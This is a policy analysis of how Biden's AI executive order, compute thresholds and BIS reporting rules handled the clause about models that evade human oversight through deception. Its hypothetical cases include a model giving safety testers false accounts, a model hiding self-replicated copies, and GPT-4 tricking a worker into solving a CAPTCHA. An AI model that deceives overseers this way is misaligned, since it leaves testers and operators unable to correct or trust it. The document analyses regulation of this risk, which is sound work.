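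Matching the clause is probably not enough to meet the definition. A model that cheats at online chess and always fools the hobbyist supervising it would evade human oversight by deception without threatening anyone's security. The definition's examples describe ways in which a task can pose a serious risk, so someone applying the definition would still have to show that the risk was serious.

The drawback of this flexibility was vagueness, which many experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* independently complained about in existing definitions of dangerous abilities. The paper warns that unclear definitions could lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability, or too little, if they were unsure whether the law would protect them for reporting.

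### Three invented models

The table shows how the evasion clause would apply to three hypothetical models that each have 100 billion parameters and meet the definition's other conditions on data, training method and breadth.

| Invented model | Loss-of-control reading | Misuse reading |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads its developer's safety testers | Matches | Matches only if a person could use the same skill to escape oversight |
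| Helps a company hide illegal weapons work from a regulator | Does not match | Matches |
| Works in ways that nobody can explain, but conceals nothing | Does not match | Does not match |

The first model gives its testers false accounts of what it has done, and they approve it to run a power grid. This is the clearest case of loss of control, because the testers would have stopped the model if they had known the truth. The model would still meet the definition if it deceived them only when instructed to, since the definition is about performance. If any competent tester could see through its accounts, it would probably fall short of a "high level" of performance. Honest mistakes are harder to classify, but if a model misleads its testers by giving wrong answers at random, it would be a stretch to call that evasion.

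The second model does what the company tells it to. Nobody has lost control of it, so under the loss-of-control reading it does not match the clause. It could still be a dual-use foundation model, because hiding illegal weapons work poses a serious risk to security and the definition's three examples are not exhaustive.

The third model is opaque, but it reports its actions accurately and stops when its operators tell it to. They may have good reason to distrust it, since they cannot check how it reaches its conclusions. A very broad reading of "obfuscation" and "oversight" might cover it, but would also cover most other large models. The clause would apply if the model began using its opacity to hide actions that its operators would have stopped.

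## Which models had to be reported?

Whether a company had to report a model depended on how much computation it used, or planned to use, to train the model, not on whether the model met the evasion clause. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that fools its developer's safety testers would meet the clause. But its developer would have had to report it only if it trained, or planned to train, the model on more than about 167 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. That is more than ten times what Meta used for its largest model of 2024.

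### The thresholds in Section 4.2(b)

Section 4.2(a) of the order covers companies that are developing, or show an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Since nobody can test a model that is only planned, Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until then, three interim thresholds applied, as set out in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*:

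- for "any model", more than 10^26 operations in training, whether on whole numbers or decimals;
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, if the machines shared a data center and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The first threshold does not mention dangerous tasks, breadth or number of parameters. The second departs even further from the definition, because a model trained mostly on DNA would probably not meet its "broad data" requirement. A company could have argued that a model had to meet both the definition and a threshold, since Section 4.2(a) is about potential dual-use foundation models, but the biological threshold would then have covered almost nothing.

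BIS kept this approach in its proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule's trigger was "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. BIS left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data center.

### How much computation is 10^26 operations?

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. BIS also proposed counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

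Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The model easily meets the definition's size condition, but its training uses only about a sixteenth of the computation needed to reach the threshold. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold if trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was one of the largest models that anyone could download. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, or 38 percent of the 10^26 that would have triggered a report.

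A cluster at the order's threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40 percent of that speed the same cluster would take 29 days. At full speed, it could reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes.

Such a cluster would be enormous by 2023 standards. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI give the speed of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, as 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 320,000 chips to meet the threshold, and a single chip would take about 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Their paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates that renting newer chips for a training run of that size would cost about $70 million. They call their rental price optimistic, and the estimate excludes staff and earlier experiments.

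### Which companies and models crossed the line?

In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It also wrote that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It cited an April 2024 study by Epoch AI in which the largest models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This is compatible with the estimate of up to 15 companies, because a company could exceed the cluster threshold without having trained a model above 10^26.

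The drafters had set the threshold for the next generation of models. The European Union's AI Act used a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which several models had already passed. The October 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* projected that the leading models would exceed the American threshold in 2024 or 2025.

The first known model to do so was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. The table gives Epoch's estimates for several leading models.

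| Model | Developer | Announced or released | Estimated training operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably not |
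| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Perhaps |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes |

Epoch AI calls its training compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, which includes the 10^26 reporting threshold. When developers publish too little to calculate training compute, Epoch often estimates it from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In July 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but developers may have kept larger ones secret.

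Companies also had to report planned and ongoing training, so the duty could apply before a model was finished. xAI had presumably begun training Grok-3 before the order was revoked on January 20, 2025, and may well have had to report it to the government.

### Why count computation instead of testing for danger?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can tell before training whether a model will cross it, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Heim and Koessler add that companies already estimate the computation carefully because large training runs are expensive. A cloud provider can check how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. Evading the threshold is also difficult, because a developer that cuts computation without improving its methods usually gets a weaker model.

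The evasion clause would have made a poor trigger by comparison. A regulator would have had to judge a model's ability to deceive while the model was still changing, and the company could have disputed the result. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for deception, because a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also oppose compute triggers, warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that triggers based on dangerous properties create such "perverse incentives".

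Training computation alone is a weak indicator of a model's danger. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler consider each of these links imperfect and call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to find the models that need testing. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

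By that standard, Biden's order used its threshold sensibly, because crossing it led to reports rather than a ban. The EU's law also lets a developer argue that its model is not dangerous despite crossing the threshold. Section 4.2 had no such exemption, so developers had to report even a harmless model above 10^26.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes the order and later export rules for defining advanced AI by inputs such as computation and chip performance rather than by its observed effects in real operations. This criticism is reasonable for restrictions, which ought to depend on what a model does. But the order was meant to give officials early warning, and real-world effects appear too late for that.

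### Could a fixed number keep up?

Sara Hooker, a contributor to the 2023 paper, later called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). One reason is that better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computation, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned.

The drafters had anticipated this by requiring regular updates, but it is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since more and smaller companies can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. Epoch projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model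 Count* (2025) predicted 81 by the end of 2028. BIS left the threshold at 10^26 in its 2024 proposal.

Some small models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models, and they were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such tools. Developers can also make a general-purpose model more capable without crossing the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging an already trained one. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes these methods from an earlier analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos, which also includes a fourth, using more computation when the model runs.

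Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter need not catch everything, and that other laws can deal with dangerous small models. This argument is stronger for biology, where the order had a separate threshold, than for deception, where it had none. Pistillo and Villalobos, despite the loopholes they found, expected regulators to keep using compute thresholds. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), they explain that the thresholds are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

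### What if a model does its thinking later?

The fourth method became much more important when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month BIS published its proposal. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Such models often do better when given more time, without further training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training.

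*Beyond Training* suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a model that reasons longer or makes many attempts might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that requires 10^26 in a model that answers immediately. Neither the order nor the EU's law imposed any duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), agrees that this threatens the whole approach, but says a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation at run time, because its performance would stop improving. Counting run-time computation would also be awkward, since the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. As one possible fix, Ord considers a second, lower training threshold for some systems.

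Before o1 appeared, Heim and Koessler argued that improvements made after the main training stage were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. OpenAI's next releases somewhat weakened that view. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training. But Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more again.

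These later stages also make training harder to measure. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the main stage and 2 × 10^25 in later ones. The total is above the threshold only if the later stages count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main stage. BIS's definition of training included fine-tuning, but the proposal did not specify whether to add the stages together. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions, such as whether a company should count a run that failed and had to restart, or the computation it used to generate artificial training data.

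### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Spending changes less abruptly than training methods, and legislators understand it better. A rule for companies could also address risks that don't come from a single model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Dean Ball wrote this before joining the White House science office under Trump.

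In 2024 the two approaches would probably have covered many of the same companies, since only rich ones could afford to cross the compute threshold. They could differ for a small developer that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model. A spending test would miss that developer, and a compute test might too. Spending, like compute, is a proxy for danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training computation as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, but accepts that any threshold based on computation, revenue or spending involves trade-offs.

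### Where the definition could still matter

Section 4.2(b) did not require the Secretary of Commerce to keep using computation to decide which models had to be reported. A later Secretary could have added a test of abilities, and the order's definition of dual-use foundation models would have been the natural basis for it.

The definition also mattered once a company had notified BIS. Under the proposal, BIS would then have asked about the company's "dual-use foundation models", including their training, weights and test results. A company with a model above 10^26 could have replied that the questions did not apply because the model performed poorly at every dangerous task. That reply would have done little to help the company, because BIS could also have asked about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

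The evasion clause could have mattered more for a company's smaller models. Suppose a company notified BIS of one huge training run and also had a 100-billion-parameter model that could fool its safety testers well enough to pose a serious risk. The smaller model would not have triggered a report by itself. But the company might still have had to disclose it, because it met the definition of a dual-use foundation model and BIS's questions had to cover "any ongoing or planned activities" related to such models. The same could have applied to a company that had notified BIS only of a large computing cluster.

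The company could reasonably have argued that BIS did not mean to ask about smaller models, because BIS wrote in the proposal's introduction that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models "that meet technical conditions". A developer with neither a large training run nor a large cluster would not have received the questions at all, however well its model could deceive people.

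## What did developers have to tell the government, and under what power?

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department which large models they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and what their red teams had found. The order did not expressly require them to report whether a model could deceive its overseers, although its definition listed that as one of three dangers. The Defense Production Act gave the department the power to require these reports. Critics objected that Biden was using a law about military supplies to regulate AI.

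### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring developers of potential dual-use foundation models to provide the government with information "on an ongoing basis".

A company had to describe its current and planned training and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected it from "sophisticated threats". For example, a foreign intelligence service might try to slip corrupted examples into the training data, and the developer might not notice until customers were using the model.

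The company also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them from theft. The owner and possessor can differ, since a developer may keep its weights on another company's servers.

Finally, the company had to report how its models performed in red-teaming and what it had done to meet its safety objectives. If a red team got a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and the company retrained the model to refuse, it would have to report both.

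Owners of large computing clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location, and total computing power. A cloud provider that rented out such a cluster would have had to report this even if it never trained a model.

Companies did not need permission for any of this. A developer could release a model the day after telling the government that it had done badly in a test.

### The missing test for deception

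The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from NIST, which had 270 days to write it. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on four subjects. The table compares those subjects with the three examples in the definition.

| Danger | Example in Section 3(k) | Interim test results under Section 4.2(a) |
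|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological only |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting software flaws automatically | Finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them |
| Acting through software | None | Using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" |
| Copying itself | None | "self-replication or propagation" |
| Evading control or oversight by deception or obfuscation | The evasion clause | None |

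The mismatch may have arisen because the drafters drew on different texts. The interim list resembles the AI companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023, while the evasion clause probably came from the paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

If a developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train the earlier hypothetical model that misleads safety testers, it would have had to report the training, who owned the weights and how they were protected. But nothing in the interim list clearly required the developer to report that the model misled its testers, which officials would most have wanted to know.

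Some evidence of deception might still have reached the government. A test of self-replication could show a model hiding its copies from the people running the computers. The item on influencing events could cover the test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, since the model used an online service to get something done. Neither item would cover a model that only gave its testers a false account of its work.

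Commerce could also argue that the list of four subjects was a minimum, because companies had to describe their safety measures and the description had to "include" results on those subjects. If a developer had retrained its model to stop lying to testers, it would have had to mention the retraining to describe its safety measures honestly.

A second limitation, which applied to all four subjects, was that companies had to report only tests they had already chosen to run, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report. NIST's guidance could have filled both gaps by recommending more tests, but the drafts on misuse from its AI Safety Institute did not cover loss of control.

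### The survey of January 26, 2024

BIS issued its first demand for information 88 days after Biden signed the order, two days before the deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

The government has said little else about the survey. In January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had begun compelling companies to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. The announcement apparently referred to this survey, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a law firm's note to clients. BIS called the survey a "pilot survey" in a September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and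 Security, 2024).

BIS did not name the survey's recipients in either the press release or its proposed rule. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to report on their future models. That was a reasonable guess about who would get the survey, but the article came out more than two months before BIS sent it.

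At least some companies evidently replied, because BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the survey. BIS also promised that companies whose answers were complete would not have to repeat them. No public account of the answers appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS asked about deception or whether any company volunteered information about it.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act explains much of this silence. If a company asks the government to keep its information confidential, officials may not publish it unless the president determines that withholding it would be against the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

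### How the proposed reporting rule would have worked

The order called for information on an ongoing basis, which a one-time survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a regular procedure and gave the public 30 days to comment.

The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centers. Because the proposal mentioned foreign branches of US companies but not subsidiaries, the law firm Steptoe inferred that BIS had left subsidiaries out.

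Under the proposal in the Federal Register, a developer would have gone through these steps:

1. **Notice.** Each quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July or October, the developer emails BIS about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds that it plans in the next six months. A notice on April 15 covers plans up to October 15.
2. **Questions.** BIS replies with detailed questions, and the developer has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
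3. **Corrections.** If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 days to resubmit them. BIS can also ask it to clarify an answer, which it must do within seven days unless it requests an extension.
4. **Nothing to report.** A developer with no further activity above the thresholds must confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. It can then stop writing to BIS until it has something new to report.

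Developers would have filed notices every three months covering the next six months, so BIS would usually have been told about a planned training run twice before it began. Their reporting duty would have continued after the run ended. A developer that announced a run in April 2025 and had no further activity above the thresholds would have had to keep confirming this until January 2027.

BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Divided among 15 companies, the total is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work per quarter. BIS did not show how it reached the 5,000-hour estimate. A company that needed lawyers, engineers and security staff to approve every answer could easily have spent more time.

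Anyone who willfully failed to report would have faced up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same maximum penalty as an official who leaked the reports. Such a training run costs tens of millions of dollars, so the threat of prison would have mattered more than the fine.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It promised to treat every submission as confidential, which legally bars publication but does not prevent hacking. At the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's March 2024 hearing, *White House Overreach on AI*, Representative Nancy Mace cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who feared that the reports would give foreign adversaries a list of American AI computing centers to spy on or attack.

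### How the proposal treated the evasion clause

In the introduction to its proposal, BIS quoted the definition of a dual-use foundation model only as far as the words about serious risk, leaving out all three examples. The binding text later in the proposal includes all three, one of which is the evasion clause. In their press release, BIS officials named the weapons and cyber examples when explaining the purpose of red-teaming, but did not mention evasion.

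The proposal would nevertheless have made it easier for BIS to ask about deception. The binding text required BIS to ask for results from "relevant" red-teaming, without the interim list of four subjects and without waiting for NIST. BIS would have written the questions, so it could have treated a test of deception as relevant, especially since the rule's definition listed that danger.

BIS also added a fourth topic, covering other information about the models' safety and reliability and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. In the proposal's introduction, BIS presented this topic as part of Section 4.2(a), but the order's list does not include it. A company that objected to a question about deception could have pointed out the discrepancy. BIS could have answered that the Defense Production Act let it ask for more than the order required.

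Even with these changes, BIS could only have collected information. Steptoe noted that the rule would not have let BIS order a company to change its security or testing, but suggested that companies might want to fix problems BIS asked about, since the government's analysis of the answers could affect later policy. Mayer Brown also expected the reports to influence future regulation, possibly including further licensing controls on AI.

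### What the Future of Life Institute wanted to add

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, supported the rule but wanted it to do more. Its public comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), made five recommendations. The first three would have produced better evidence about models, including any that deceived their testers.

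FLI wanted each company's first report to summarize its earlier work and existing safety measures, because plans for the next six months mean little without that background. It also wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. Under BIS's timetable, a developer that found such an ability in late April might not have had to send another notice until mid-July, and that notice would have covered only training and clusters.

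In its second recommendation, on the quality of test results, FLI asked for raw data and anomalous results as well as averages, and for anonymous profiles of the testers listing their expertise and conflicts of interest. Chaudhry's main example was biological attacks, where a single incident could be catastrophic. The same reasoning applies to deception. If a model lied to its testers in three of a thousand trials, a company might dismiss those trials as outliers, and an average would hide them.

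Third, FLI proposed a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS directly. This would have helped if a company misled the government, or if its researchers disagreed about what a test meant and managers reported only the more reassuring view.

FLI's last two recommendations were about hardware. It wanted a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, with reports from chipmakers and data centers that BIS could compare with the developers' own. Over time, it wanted the chips to help verify their location and use. Chaudhry mentioned that such mechanisms could later support licensing with revocable permissions. Such licensing would have gone well beyond collecting information and strengthened the case of those who thought the order was already disguised regulation.

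On the day BIS issued the survey, Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reported that industry advocates opposed compulsory reporting on projects that used immense computing power.

### The power to demand information

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Title I lets the president require factories to fill government orders first, and Title III lets him spend money to expand production. The AI reporting requirement is based on Section 705, which is in Title VII, a collection of miscellaneous powers.

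Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect records as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence clarifying that this power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support national defense.

Under the section, an official with the proper authority must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet for AI, because the companies held the details of their unreleased models.

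Biden's order cited the act only in general terms. In its proposal, BIS cited Section 705 specifically and argued that requiring reports on AI would serve the act's purpose. It said that the armed forces' suppliers already used AI in their products, that dual-use foundation models could improve those products, and that foreign governments and industries were working to adopt such models. BIS concluded that the United States had to make sure its own suppliers could get these models, and that to do so the government needed to know who was building them.

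BIS then argued that the models had to be reliable and secure as well as available. A model that behaves unpredictably could cause a fatal accident in a weapon or a vehicle, and an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. Officials needed test results and security details to judge which models the defense industry could rely on. They also had to prepare that industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

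The evasion clause fits the argument about reliability quite well, because a military supplier has an obvious interest in knowing whether a model hides mistakes from the people supervising it. BIS did not make this point. It wrote about unpredictable behavior and accidents, and did not mention deception in its introduction.

### The objection that Biden had stretched the act

Shortly after Biden signed the order, the law firm Morrison Foerster asked in *The AI Executive Order* whether the compulsory disclosures fell within the powers Congress had granted. Republican politicians soon argued that they did not. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Politico that there was "not a national emergency" on AI.

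On February 2, 2024, Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes and his counterparts in 19 other states wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, they argued that the act allows a president to order materials for military defense but not to supervise the development of a new technology. They objected to "mandatory testing and reporting requirements". It is less clear that testing was mandatory than that reporting was, because the interim provision covered only tests a company had already conducted.

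Mace made the states' argument at the March hearing, calling this use of the act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into one for restraining innovation. Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, praised the order in his opening statement but did not address the argument about the act.

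Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made a more detailed case to the hearing in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). He argued that the act exists to increase defense production in emergencies. He acknowledged that Section 705 was probably the relevant provision and that the government commonly used it for "industrial base assessments". But he argued that those assessments help officials decide where to expand production, whereas reporting duties would, if anything, discourage companies from building large models.

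Chilson also argued that, under the Constitution, only Congress can make laws. It was considering dozens of AI bills at the time, and he said the president could not preempt its decision with a general reference to a 1950 statute. Finally, he argued that there was no emergency, because AI had developed over decades, the United States was ahead, and most of the harms Biden listed, such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, were ordinary subjects for legislation. He added that the duties were "ongoing", so the supposed emergency had no end.

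Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, concedes more to the government. She accepts that Section 705 is broadly worded and gives the president considerable discretion, but she argues that its wording limits this discretion to administering the act, whose purpose is to secure supplies for national defense. Past presidents had used the act for tangible needs such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines, while AI was not in short supply.

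Mehra draws on a 1990s case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, about an order President Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing. That law let the president do what he considered necessary, but a federal appeals court still required a clear link between his order and the law's purpose. She also thinks courts might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has handed over a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress has made that clear.

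### The reply from the statute's own words

Section 705 does not require an emergency, so the argument that there was none is weak as a reading of that section. The act's statement of policy, as Mehra quotes it, covers defense needs "during peacetime" as well as in emergencies. BIS regularly uses the same power to survey industries, and Steptoe mentions a recent survey of semiconductor companies.

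The 2003 sentence about industry studies is the best textual support for the reports. BIS proposed to put the new rule among its existing regulations on industrial base surveys and to collect the answers under an existing paperwork approval for those surveys. Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the proposal built on a "long history" of surveying the defense industry. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) quoted an earlier defense of the order, that this was "really just an information gathering exercise" and not an approval process.

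That reply works best for questions about training plans, computing clusters and cybersecurity, which resemble what BIS asks other industries. BIS says most of its surveys cover matters such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. The reply fits red-team results less well. Officials can learn something about a model's safety from testing whether it can copy itself, but the result bears only indirectly on the industry's capacity to support national defense. BIS needed its argument about reliability to connect safety to that capacity.

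The critics sometimes attacked reasons that Section 4.2(a) did not give. Mehra faulted the reporting requirements for resting on concerns about discrimination, labeling and job losses, but those concerns come from general passages elsewhere in the order. Section 4.2(a) has its own statement of purpose, which mentions national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Chilson quoted only the part of that statement before those words. Still, a president cannot bring a measure within the act just by mentioning national defense, and the order explained the connection much less fully than BIS did almost a year later.

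BIS's proposal also nominally answered Chilson's point about production by saying that officials would use the reports to decide whether they needed to stimulate the development of dual-use foundation models. This reason was not very convincing when companies were already investing heavily in such models. It was more convincing to argue that the armed forces' suppliers needed to know which models were safe to use, because investment alone would not have given them that information.

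BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours of work a year makes the major questions argument harder to support on cost. Even at $500 an hour, the whole industry would spend $2.5 million a year. Mehra acknowledges that specific figures were not readily available, but suggests that compliance might require significant investment and delay new products. She also cites AI's political importance, which does not depend on the hours compliance takes.

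Her proposed alternative shows that much of the dispute was about the order's justification. She thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would also let the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is more than Biden demanded. Such an order could probably have included questions about deception if the government had tied them to a specific threat, such as a foreign agent using a model to hide an attack on a power grid.

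No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to demand much more, by making Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the Title I power to compel companies from the Title VII power to obtain information, which Biden had used.

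Congress could settle part of the argument by rewriting the statute. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a House bill that would, among other changes to Title VII, revise the definition of national defense and the provisions on collecting information and on penalties.

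## What else did federal agencies do with the clause?

Federal agencies quoted the evasion clause several times in 2024, but they did far less work on it than on weapons and cyberattacks. NTIA declined to analyze loss of control because it considered the subject too speculative, and NIST limited its draft guidance to deliberate misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tested two leading models before their release, but deception was not among the areas it examined. President Biden came closest to developing the clause in a memorandum of October 24, 2024. He told the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behavior autonomously, but the instruction did not mention deception.

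### NTIA's report on open models

In Executive Order 14110, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download, and on what policies would suit them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited comments on February 26, 2024, and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on July 30.

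NTIA advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the open models then available. In its *Recommendations* chapter, it wrote that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out forever. It also wrote that a ban would deprive officials and researchers of the evidence they needed to decide. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

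NTIA proposed that officials keep a list of possible dangers, including unlikely ones, and choose warning signs for each, a threshold for each sign, and a set of possible responses. Officials could have applied this method to the evasion clause by, for example, tracking how often the best models misled their testers and considering limits on releasing weights once the rate passed a certain level. The closest warning sign that NTIA suggested was the ability of AI agents "to manipulate the external environment", which an agent can do without deceiving anyone.

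NTIA wanted officials to look for warning signs in closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model learned to deceive its overseers, the government would have that long to act before anyone could download a model that could do the same. But officials would get this warning only if somebody tested closed models for deception. NTIA expected the U.S. AI Safety Institute's planned tests to help officials predict the risks of open models.

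The report's chapter on dangers, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, covers "marginal" risks, meaning the extra danger that open models create. This approach works well for weapons, because officials can ask how much a novice could learn from a model beyond what a search engine provides. It works less well for evasion of human control, because search engines don't pose that risk and so give officials no obvious baseline.

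FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that NTIA considered risks to areas such as national security and privacy. NTIA gave loss of control much less attention, and wrote in its glossary footnote on the evasion clause that it could not yet discuss such risks in depth. It did recommend research on "risks of human deception", which it listed after weapons and cybersecurity, matching the order of the three examples in the definition. The phrase may refer to the evasion clause, but it could equally mean propaganda or fraud.

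NTIA mostly suggested remedies for human wrongdoing, such as better filters for fraudulent emails, limits on access to data about weapons, and controls on dangerous physical materials. None would do much about a model that gave its operator a false account of its work.

NTIA also used the order's definition loosely, treating "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms while acknowledging that not all foundation models have dual-use abilities. It also doubted the value of the definition's minimum size. Meta's Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion parameters, too few to qualify, yet it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several standard tests. NTIA listed ten factors that officials could use to build better definitions, such as training data, versatility and performance on particular tasks, but did not include deception.

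### NIST's guidance on misuse

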